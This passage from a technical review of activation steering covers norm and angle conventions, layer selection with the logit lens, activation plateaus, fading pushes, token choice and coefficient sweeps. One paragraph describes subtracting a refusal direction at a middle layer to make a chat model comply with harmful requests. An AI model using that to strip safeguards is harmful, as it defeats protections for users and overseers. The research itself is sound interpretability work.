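η = γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c

If the token starts at right angles to u, reaching a cosine of 0.7 requires an η of about 0.98, so the added vector is nearly as long as the stream. The required η is about 0.88 if the token starts at a cosine of 0.1, and 1.08 if it starts at −0.1. The cosine and η are nearly interchangeable for small pushes but diverge for large ones. For example, reaching a cosine of 0.9 from a right angle requires an η of about 2.1.

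### Separating angle from norm

To separate the effects of direction and length, Aparin and Gaintseva write an activation as

h = ‖h‖ · (cu + √(1 − c²) · w)

where w is a unit vector at right angles to u that represents everything else in the activation. They then compare six ways to change c, the norm or both:

| Method | New activation | Keeps the norm? | Same final cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
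| Addition | h + αu | No | No |
| Addition with rescaling | ‖h‖ · (h + αu)/‖h + αu‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αu, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | ‖h‖ · (γu + √(1 − γ²) · w) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | h turned toward u by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering with norm scaling | β‖h‖ · (γu + √(1 − γ²) · w) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For each of their seven models and four datasets, the researchers computed u as a normalized difference in means from 256 pairs of completions. They steered at every token position, three-quarters of the way through the network. The target behaviors were truthful answers on TruthfulQA, positive continuations on the movie-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, and non-toxic continuations on CivilComments. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the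 methods with one global strength, they searched for the value that gave the desired average cosine.

Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset in the probe experiments described earlier, rescaling the activations to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes that received only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, even in Gemma.

The norm did affect how much damage steering caused. Matched addition and spherical steering give an activation the same direction and differ only in the length they give it. For an activation that starts at right angles to u, matched addition multiplies the norm by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at a target cosine γ of 0.3 and 1.40 at 0.7. At high target cosines, matched addition raised perplexity much less than spherical steering did and preserved more MMLU accuracy, while scores on the target behaviors were similar on average.

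The last method in the table tests the effect of length directly. These are the average results with the original norm and with a norm 20% larger. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and gains on the target behaviors are in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Gain, original norm | Gain, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
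| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The 1.8-fold improvement mentioned earlier comes from the last row, and the larger norm gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that target. But an average perplexity 84 times the normal level is still disastrous, and the gain on the target behavior is smaller than at a cosine of 0.3. At 0.3, the larger norm lowers perplexity by only about 1%, and at 0.1 it makes perplexity slightly worse. In this study, then, a larger norm improves stability substantially only where steering has already done serious damage. Since 1.2 was the largest multiplier tested, an even larger norm might have done better at high targets.

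Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a residual stream of fixed length has limited capacity, so expressing one concept strongly leaves less room for the rest of the context. But RMSNorm discards the stream's length, so lengthening the stream can help only by making its direction harder for later layers to change.

Two other comparisons in the study show that a stream with a larger norm isn't always more stable. Addition with and without rescaling produces the same directions with different norms, but perplexity was similar at every strength. Fixed rotation and addition with rescaling both keep the norm, but rotation raised perplexity far more at large angles.

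Outlier tokens might explain both results. When the first token's norm is hundreds of times the typical value, adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, whether or not the researcher rescales the sum. Fixed rotation and per-token targets turn that token as much as the others. If a token starts at right angles to u, spherical steering at a cosine of 0.7 also shrinks the part of its activation at right angles to u by about 29%. That part includes most of the massive activations that the model relies on, and matched addition leaves it unchanged. Repeating the comparison without steering the outlier tokens would test this explanation.

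### Methods that preserve the norm

Several recent methods restore the original norm exactly. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* does so because norms at a given layer vary little between inputs. This is true of Llama and Qwen at the last prompt token, where a 20% increase in norm is roughly two to three standard deviations. But the results above show that a residual stream with an unusually large norm can be less harmful than one with its original norm, at least after a large rotation.

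In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) argue that changes in norm cause generated text to collapse, and they get more stable text with a rotation that preserves the norm. Their method also steers only selected layers, which could account for some of the improvement. Vu and Nguyen's rotation formula, as Dang and Ngo print it, also preserves the norm, although they claim it doesn't. The formula replaces the part of the activation in the rotation plane with another vector of the same length in that plane and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so by Pythagoras the total norm stays the same.

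*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) provides more direct evidence for preserving the norm. Its norm-preserving rotation was more effective on harmful prompts than a matched additive update. But the two updates also moved activations in different patterns, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the norm either.

At moderate strengths, it should matter little whether the norm is restored after the vector is added, because a vector at right angles to the residual stream lengthens it by only 2% at η = 0.2. For target cosines well above 0.3, researchers should test the same final direction with and without restoring the norm, and report perplexity for both.

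### Which convention to use

To compare directions at one layer, researchers should give the vectors equal lengths. To compare layers or models, they should use η, or a fraction of each token's norm if norms vary widely between tokens. Standard deviations and raw differences in means are better for checking whether an intervention keeps activations within their ordinary range.

Comparing addition with rotation is harder because methods that don't add a vector have no directly comparable strength setting, as Xenos and colleagues note. Researchers can instead measure the cosine that each method achieves and how much it varies across tokens, since two methods with the same average can treat individual tokens very differently. Whatever convention they use, they should report α, ‖v‖ and r, as well as the layers and tokens they steered, so that others can convert the result.

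Interventions with equal η add vectors of the same length relative to the stream, but their effects on behavior can differ. Raj steered four models toward one behavior while measuring another, using η = 0.2 at each of seven depths. The probability of the measured behavior changed by an average of about 0.036 near 42% of the way through the network, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Relative strength predicted side effects better. Among the interventions that Raj selected while limiting benchmark losses to three percentage points, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text.

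Vectors with equal η can have different effects, partly because they turn the stream by different angles. At η = 0.2, a vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 11.3 degrees, while one that has a cosine of 0.8 with the stream turns it by only 5.9 degrees. Results can differ even when the final norm and the cosine with u are the same. Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and tilted the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by about a further 22%. The output is also more sensitive to some directions than to others, even for steps of equal length.

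The total strength of an intervention also depends on how many layers and tokens are steered. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses strengths of only 0.005 to 0.05, but adds the vector after every layer. Suppose a 24-layer model is steered at 0.05 in the same direction after every layer, and no layer amplifies or cancels the additions. They would add up to 1.2 times the stream's final norm if the norm stayed constant, or about 0.72 times if it grew by 5% per layer. A null result from steering a single layer at 0.05 would therefore not contradict an effect from steering every layer at 0.05.

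## Choosing the layer and tokens, and checking that the push survives

The same relative strength can change the output at one layer and do almost nothing at another, as Raj's results at η = 0.2 showed. This is partly because components respond to different directions, so a vector that has an effect at layer 20 may have none on the components just after layer 8. A vector added early also passes through more components, each of which can amplify it, counteract it or convert it into something else. A vector added late avoids most of these changes but has less computation left to influence.

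### Predicting a good layer with the logit lens

Billa looks for good layers with the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. The lens takes the stream at an intermediate layer, applies the model's final normalization and computes logits with the usual readout vectors. The score for layer ℓ is

A(ℓ) = the share of prompts whose top-ranked token at layer ℓ is the correct answer

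This needs one ordinary run per prompt and no training. For comparison, Billa also trained a small nonlinear network at each layer to correct the stream before the readout. If the right answer appears only after this correction, the model holds the information at that layer, but not in a form that the readout vectors detect.

In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five kinds of factual prompt that Billa tried, then rose steeply. The nonlinear probe got most answers right much earlier on three of them: from layer 1 on sequences such as the days of the week, from layer 7 on geography and from layer 11 on arithmetic. Steering at layer 13 still did nothing useful. It raised the probability of the target token by 0.006 on arithmetic and by 0.000 on the other four. (Billa writes that the probe could read all five kinds by layer 15, but the paper's own table gives layers 19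 and 20 for word changes and analogies.)

To compare concepts, Billa built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, even or odd, and hot or cold. The sets used consistent templates and balanced the two answers. For each set, Billa recorded the highest lens accuracy at any layer and the largest rise in the target token's probability from adding the difference in means. The experiment covered Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Across the 23 or 24 sets that were usable in each model, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. With less uniform sets, the correlation was only 0.18.

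Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. In Gemma, half of the sets had a peak lens accuracy below 0.1, and steering barely affected them. Among the sets above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma and Pythia but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

### Strength and depth as rival explanations

Billa added raw differences in means, so some concepts received a much stronger push than others. The paper's vector lengths for ten concepts in Gemma range from 2.4 to 149. The shortest vector, for natural and artificial things, had no effect. The vector for continents, with a length of 112.5, raised the target's probability by 0.198. From the paper's figures, the steering effect across these ten concepts has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with vector length and 0.55 with lens accuracy. Ten concepts are too few to show which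 predicts the effect better, but length is clearly a serious alternative to lens accuracy.

In the set about even and odd numbers, for example, lens accuracy reached 0.265, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. Billa attributes the weak effect to the direction, because more than 13,000 tokens rank above the target when the readout vectors score the direction itself. But the steering vector was also only 13.9 long, an eighth the length of the vector for continents. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

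Strength could also explain some of the difference between layers. Billa doesn't report the length of the vectors or the norm of the stream at each layer, so readers can't tell from the paper whether η was the same at layers 13 and 22.

Depth is a further confounder, because lens accuracy and steering effects both rise toward the end of the network. Their rank correlation was 0.78 over the 26 layers and five kinds of factual prompt, but fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37, which was not statistically significant. Even 0.51 may overstate the relationship, because the control removes a steady trend with depth, whereas both measures stay near zero for most of the network and then rise abruptly. Neighboring layers also give similar results, so the 130 data points provide less evidence than 130 independent ones would.

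Another measurement in the paper adds to this doubt. Billa added small random vectors at each layer and recorded how far the logits moved per unit of vector length. This measurement doesn't involve any concept, but its rank correlation with the steering effect was between −0.73 and −0.99, and on three of the five kinds of prompt it was stronger than the correlation for lens accuracy. One likely reason is that the stream's norm grows across layers. Even if a push of the same relative size moved the logits equally far at every layer, the movement per unit of length would fall as the norm rose.

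A simple rule gives a better idea of how much the lens helps in practice. The table compares the rise in the target's probability at the best of Gemma's 26 layers with the rise at layers selected using other rules. Billa excluded the final layer from the lens rule because lens accuracy on geography peaked there even though steering there had almost no effect.

| Prompts | Best layer | Highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Most accurate linear probe |
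|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens beat the fixed late layer by small margins on two kinds of prompt and tied on the rest. A linear probe was a much worse guide to which layer to use. The tuned lens, a more accurate lens that learns a correction for each layer, was also a worse guide. The layer chosen with it gave the full effect on geography, but 8% of the best effect on analogies and a slightly negative effect on arithmetic.

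Billa attributes the lens's success to the readout being roughly linear, so that adding a vector d changes the logits by about what the readout gives for d alone. This approximation ignores the layers between the intervention and the readout. It is fair two layers from the end but poor in the middle of the network, where later layers can turn a vector that matches no particular word into a change of behavior. A layer with low lens accuracy may therefore still be steerable, as Murphy and Brostow's success halfway through the network suggests.

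Refusal, for example, spreads over a whole answer. Billa steered it in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer chat model, and used how well the direction separated harmful from harmless requests to predict which layer would work. Steering worked from layer 8 onward. Subtracting half the difference in means at layer 13 made the model comply, while doing the same at layer 0 did not change its answers. Subtracting twice the difference produced repetitive text.

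For single-word answers, lens accuracy is a low-compute way to shortlist late layers. It can also work across models. Accuracy in the smaller Qwen model predicted which concepts Billa could steer in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.85. For other behaviors, the search should include middle layers.

### Activation plateaus

A small push can also fail because the model's output hardly responds to small changes in the stream, whatever their direction. In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, where the output barely changes until a push exceeds a certain size. They were testing an idea about how models cope with noise, and their first experiments used GPT-2 small.

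In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the size of these plateaus. Near the start of the network, they moved the residual stream at the last token of a ten-token prompt toward another point in steps of 0.5. After each step, they measured how far the final layer's activations had moved. This distance grew slowly at first, then rose sharply. The steepest rise came after 41 steps on average when the target was another real activation, and after 52 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

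These steps add up to a length of about 21 toward real activations and 26 toward random points. A typical activation had a norm of about 56, so the steepest rise came at an η of roughly 0.37 and 0.47, respectively. A push at η = 0.1 would have ended at step 11. The standard deviation was about ten steps, so some prompts left the plateau much sooner than others.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies beyond the edge. They ran the model on two prompts, took the stream after the first layer at the last token of each, and moved in a straight line from one activation, A, to the other, B:

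h(t) = A + t(B − A), with t from 0 to 1

For one pair of prompts, ending in "was very" and "was in", Qwen2-0.5B's output barely changed near either prompt's activation and jumped in between. The two activations seemed to lie in separate stable regions, each with its own prediction. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate.

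The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump was sharper in larger models and in models with more training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was still present but smoother when they changed the stream after layer 7 instead of layer 1. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly, but Gemma was an exception.

A steering vector doesn't usually lead to one particular activation, so these results can't supply a minimum η for steering. They do show that researchers can't safely extrapolate from a weak push, because an output that is flat at η = 0.05 and 0.1 may still jump at 0.4. They also give one reason the same η could work late in the network and fail early on, where more layers follow and the plateaus are flatter. Giglemiani and colleagues found that plateaus were harder to see in KL divergence than in the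 distance between activations, so a sensitive measure of the output may pick up a small change even on a plateau.

### Evidence for feature-specific error correction

The theory behind the plateau experiments starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. To compute with these features, the model would have to suppress that noise while still responding to real signals. A push along one feature's direction should therefore leave the plateau sooner than a push along a mixture of two.

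Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They turned the activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction without changing its norm, and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. They chose layers so far apart because Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, had found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement. For each direction, they recorded the smallest turn that took the median response over 30 short texts past a threshold. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

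(x/x₁)^p + (y/x₂)^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions when the response crosses the threshold, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse and the pure directions have no special status. If p is larger, mixtures need a longer push. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
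|---|---|---|
| Difference in means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into features) | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO (a search for directions that most change later layers) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
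| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The random pairs are the best control because they differ from the first row only in lacking a shared concept. The result for differences in means also held in five other models, at layers 5, 10 and 20, and with KL divergence as the measure. The average was between 2.24 and 2.63 in all of these tests.

The advantage is small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either direction alone, which is 6% longer at p = 2.42. A concept direction that contains some of another feature will therefore lose little to this mechanism. The mechanism also doesn't explain a null result along a true feature direction, because it makes the model more responsive to such directions than to mixtures of them.

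Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the plateaus might instead come from a general robustness that training produces, or from later layers pulling unusual activations back toward the normal range. Their preliminary attempts to find features by searching for a high p also turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B don't fit well with the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted but did not explain.

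In a sample of steered text from the same experiments, turning the activation by 20 degrees toward a "female" direction at layer 2, or by 30 degrees toward a "poverty" direction, changed how the model continued a neutral sentence. With a vector added at right angles to the stream, it would take an η of 0.36 to turn the stream 20 degrees and 0.58 to turn it 30. These pushes are much stronger than those behind many null results, although a single prompt can't establish a threshold.

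### Pushes that fade

A push can be large enough to detect at the next layer and still disappear before the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Stories in Space* while studying how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rates the emotions in a story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the stream while the model read the story without the question. The probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings well, with a typical error of 0.09 when the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

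Adding the probe's direction at a single layer did not change the ratings. To find out why, the researchers used probes to read the steered activations at later layers. The happiness reading rose at the steered layer, then returned to normal within a few layers. When they added probe directions at every layer from 7 to 14, the increase lasted to the output and the ratings changed. Adding a difference-in-means direction changed the ratings even when it was applied at only one layer.

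Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the single push, an instance of self-repair. The single push may also have been too weak. Eight pushes add up to a much stronger intervention than one, and the paper doesn't report a single push of the same total length. Similarly, the difference in means may have worked because it was longer than the probe directions. The researchers scaled the probe directions to length 1 but defined the difference in means without rescaling it, and they don't give the relative strength of either.

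The fading also has more than one possible explanation. Each layer had its own probe, so the probe readings could fall because later layers wrote the opposite of the push, because the residual stream grew relative to the push, or because the push continued in a form that the later probes didn't detect.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, show how much an effective push can change as it passes through later layers. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, each at a different layer, to improve a model's answers to math problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model, the vector at layer 14 raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%. They then compared the change that this vector caused at later layers with the vectors trained at those layers. The cosine similarity was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17 and 0.11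 at layer 20. The layer-14 vector still improved accuracy, so a low similarity to a later layer's own vector doesn't mean that the push has faded.

### A normalization layer that limits a vector

Most single-layer vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B brought accuracy to between 35% and 40%, but two neighboring layers did much worse.

| Steered layer | Accuracy, sampled answers | Accuracy, most likely token each time |
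|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |

To locate the problem, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered once they placed the vector after the normalization layer at the start of layer 25. Normalization limited the effect of vectors placed before it.

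A researcher who had tried only layer 24 could easily have concluded that a single vector does little for this model's reasoning. The vector did worse there even though training was free to choose the best direction and length for it. The experiment doesn't explain what is unusual about this normalization layer. Its gains may shrink the coordinates that matter, or the stream may be so large there that the vector barely changes its direction. Part of the deficit in the table seems to come from randomness in sampling, since the gap to the neighboring layers was 15 to 17 points with sampled answers and only 6 to 7 without sampling.

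To look for such a bottleneck, a researcher can compute norm(h + αv) − norm(h) at the layer after the push and divide its length by that of norm(h). This ratio is the relative size of the change that the next component receives. If the ratio is far below η, the normalization layer has shrunk the push, and moving the push one layer earlier or later may be enough to fix this.

### One token, a few tokens or all of them

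The choice of tokens interacts with the choice of layer. A vector added to one token after layer ℓ can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers after ℓ, or by changing the text that the model writes. If the vector is added after the last layer, it can affect later tokens only by changing the text.

That route can be effective. The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly raised the probability that an answer would begin with "To". When they added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

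In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) present prefix steering, which changes only the last token of the prompt and possibly the first few generated tokens. They compared steering one token, steering five tokens and steering continuously on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a math problem either in a box or in plain text. They also tested the steered models on general knowledge or mathematics.

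Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' other abilities. Continuous steering had a stronger effect in some cases. Steering OLMo 3 7B for longer increased refusals only modestly and lowered its accuracy on the knowledge test further. On the math problems, steering changed the format of the final answer even though the model wrote out its reasoning between the steered tokens and the answer.

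The comparison tested addition only at coefficients of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The best strength for continuous steering could easily lie between two of these, so its side effects may look worse than they would at that strength.

Zhu and Zhu also worked out when a strong push at one token can replace weaker pushes at many. In a single attention head, let aᵢ be the attention weight that a later token gives to position i. Adding λv at every position in a set S has about the same effect on the head's output as adding βv at position j alone, if

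β = λ · (sum of aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

Suppose 128 tokens are each steered with λ = 0.1. If a later token attends equally to all of them, steering a single token needs β = 12.8 to match this. If it gives the chosen token ten times as much weight as each of the others, β = 1.37 is enough. So steering one token can replace steering many only if later tokens attend to it strongly. The last token of a prompt may be a good choice, but a token in the middle of a sentence may need a push so large that it would destroy the activation.

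The formula assumes that the push doesn't change the attention weights, and its error grows the more the push changes them. The theory also leaves out normalization, which stops a very long vector from having a proportionally large effect. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the predicted β matched the output of 128-token steering better than the other strengths Zhu and Zhu tried. But this match was within one head, and it doesn't identify the best strength for changing behavior.

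When testing whether a model uses a direction, researchers should choose which tokens to steer based on the outcome they are measuring. If the outcome is the probability of the next token, steering the last token of the prompt may be enough and keeps the intervention easy to interpret. If the behavior develops over a long answer, a null result from steering one token is weak evidence until the researcher has also tried steering the first few generated tokens, and then all of them except those with massive activations.

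When a brief push works, a researcher can give the opening words of the steered answer to the unsteered model and let it continue. If the behavior persists, the text alone is enough to sustain it. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments don't distinguish between an effect sustained by the text and a lasting change in the activations.

### Plotting the push through later layers

The most direct way to check that the push survives is to run the model twice on the same tokens, with and without the push, and record the stream at a steered token from the steered layer onward. The researcher then plots the projections of the unsteered and steered streams, h_ℓ · u and h'_ℓ · u, at each layer. At the steered layer, they should differ by α‖v‖.

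The tokens must be identical in both runs because the comparison is not valid once the runs produce different text. The last token of the prompt works well. For later positions, the researcher can feed both runs the same prewritten answer.

The plot is much easier to interpret alongside the length of the whole difference, Δ_ℓ = h'_ℓ − h_ℓ, and the norm of the unsteered stream. Suppose the push has length 20, and the stream's norm is 100 at the steered layer and grows by 5% per layer. Ten layers later, the stream's norm is about 163. The table shows four results the researcher might find at that layer.

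| Gap between projections | Length of Δ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | The push is intact, but has fallen from 20% to 12% of the stream |
| 4 | 5 | Later layers wrote about −16 along u and cancelled most of the push |
| 4 | 40 | Little remains along u, but the push has caused large changes in other directions |
| 35 | 50 | Later layers amplified the push |

Someone who looked only at a plot of projections would misread the third case, and the results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that this case is common among pushes that work. Using a separate probe for each layer, as Bigelow and colleagues did, or a separate difference-in-means direction for each layer helps to show whether the concept is still present in a different form.

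In an ordinary transformer, the gap also reveals which component cancelled the push. The stream is a sum, so

Δ_ℓ · u = α‖v‖ + the sum over later components k of (f'_k − f_k) · u

where f_k is the output of component k in the unsteered run and f'_k is its output in the steered run. A component that opposes the push contributes a term with the opposite sign to α. If one attention module accounts for most of the loss, adding the vector after that module is an obvious next experiment. If the loss is spread over many layers, a push over a range of layers may work better, but a fair comparison needs a single push of the same total length.

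The same plot should include a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. If the random vector fades as quickly, the fading reflects how the model responds to any disturbance of that size and is not evidence about the concept. The plot should also show individual prompts alongside the average, because a push that grows on some prompts and reverses on others can look, in the average, like one that faded on all of them.

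The last thing to record is the change in the target token's logit. The difference the push makes can survive to the last layer and still be at right angles to that token's readout vector, in which case it doesn't directly raise the logit.

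## Running and reading a coefficient sweep

In a coefficient sweep, a researcher repeats one intervention at many strengths while keeping the direction, layer, tokens and prompts the same. Testing a single strength rarely shows whether the intervention was too weak, because the effect can be invisible in the text at low strengths, appear over a limited range, and disappear again at higher strengths when the text becomes incoherent.

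### Choosing the range

Researchers should choose the range in units of η, then convert it to coefficients using the measured norms. For steering at one layer, a first grid could be 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.4 and ±0.8, which covers weak and strong pushes with only 11 settings. If they add the vector after every layer, the grid has to start much lower. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* gives about 0.005 as a safe starting strength for all the models it covers. If they steer only one token, the grid may have to go higher. A normalization layer rescales that token's activation before it affects the other tokens, so even a huge push may leave the text coherent.

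Published coefficient ranges vary widely. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a push of about 3.8% of the stream's norm as no stronger than noise and aims for about 15%. Its sweep on Llama-3.2-3B ran from roughly 9% to 26% without a collapse, so it doesn't show where the usable range ends. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used coefficients up to 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, where the mean norm was 1,577, and up to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 35. The largest push in Qwen had an η of 0.63 by that mean, which included the tokens at the start of the prompt. At generated tokens the norm was about 840, so the same push had an η of about 1.2.

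The coefficient grid may also have to differ between layers. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) swept each layer on its own grid and chose the layer and coefficients together, because a layer is only useful over the range of coefficients that keeps the text readable.

A sweep in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates why the grid needs a wide range of positive and negative coefficients. The researchers steered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on 500 math problems.

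| Coefficient | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Coefficients of −1 and 1 raise accuracy over the baseline by only five and four problems. A researcher who tested only these values would have reported a null result. At ±20 the two signs have opposite effects, which is harder to explain as general damage, since that would lower accuracy on both sides. The best result is at −100, the edge of the grid, so accuracy might have risen further with a more negative coefficient. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers fitting within the limit instead of better reasoning.

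The sweep should continue on both sides of zero until the text stops being fluent or the model loses other abilities. If it ends earlier, a flat curve shows only that any effect needs a coefficient outside the tested range. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searches for the coefficient, up to 20, that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If no coefficient in that range is enough for a feature, the researchers correctly record that it needs a coefficient above 20, not that it has no effect. They also discard incoherent outputs before calculating the refusal rate. Anyone who does this should report how many outputs they discarded at each coefficient, because a rate based on the few that remain can be misleading.

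### An effect that doesn't show in the text

Researchers should save the logits as well as the generated text at every intervention strength α, because the logits can shift without changing the text. Suppose the target token's logit is 4 below the top token's, and each unit of α closes the gap by 0.5. If only these two tokens are considered, the target's probability is 1/(1 + e^gap), which rises as the gap shrinks. But greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so it won't pick the target until α exceeds 8.

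| α | Gap in logits | Target's probability | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.8% | Original token |
| 2 | 3 | 4.7% | Original token |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | Original token |
| 6 | 1 | 26.9% | Original token |
| 8 | 0 | 50.0% | Tie |
| 10 | −1 | 73.1% | Target token |

At α = 4, the target is more than six times as likely as at α = 0, but the greedy output doesn't change until α passes 8. Sampling isn't much better at detecting weak effects. At α = 2, there is a 38% chance that none of 20 sampled answers would include the target. The logit gap shows the effect from the first step because it shrinks by the same amount with each equal increase in α.

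*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this relationship to define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference between two answers, plotted against the coefficient. A slope measured at small coefficients also roughly predicts the coefficient at which the output will change, which in this example is 4/0.5 = 8. But normalization bends the line at large coefficients, and the slope can be close to zero on an activation plateau. Researchers should check individual prompts as well as the average, as with plots of the push through later layers.

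A two-way probability can be misleading because it ignores every token except the target and its rival. If a large coefficient leaves the target with a probability of 0.2% and the rival with 0.1%, the two-way probability is 67%, even though the model would almost never produce either. Recording the combined probability of both tokens makes such cases easy to spot.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

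In the example above, each unit of α changes the logit gap by the same amount. Taimeskhanov and colleagues base their theory on a simplified model in which this is always true. Each context c has its own activation h, and a matrix W maps h directly to the logits Wh, with no normalization and no layers after the intervention.

The training data are also simplified. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token z has probability a_z after contexts from its own group and a lower probability, b_z, after all others. Another simplifying assumption is that training was perfect, so the model reproduces these probabilities exactly.

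The steering vector is a difference in means, computed from equal numbers of contexts with and without the target concept. Its effect on token z depends on a quantity that they call the log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − the same average over contexts without it

For a token in the target group, M(z) is log(a_z/b_z), which is positive. If the concept makes a token eight times as likely, M(z) is log 8, or about 2.1. For all other tokens, M(z) is zero or negative.

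Because training was perfect, a token's logit is its log probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. Adding αv therefore raises the logit of z by αM(z), apart from another shared constant that softmax ignores. The steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

As α increases, log p_α(z) changes at the rate M(z) − M̄, where M̄ is the average of M over the steered distribution. Steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high M, so M̄ rises as well. A typical target token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once the average exceeds its M. Probability always rises for the tokens with the highest M and always falls for those with the lowest.

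An example vocabulary has three tokens. "Happy" has M = 1 and starts at a probability of 5%, "ecstatic" has M = 2 and starts at 0.1%, and a neutral token has M = 0 and starts at 94.9%.

| α | "Happy" | "Ecstatic" | Both target tokens | Neutral token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 4.0% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 6 | 11.0% | 88.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

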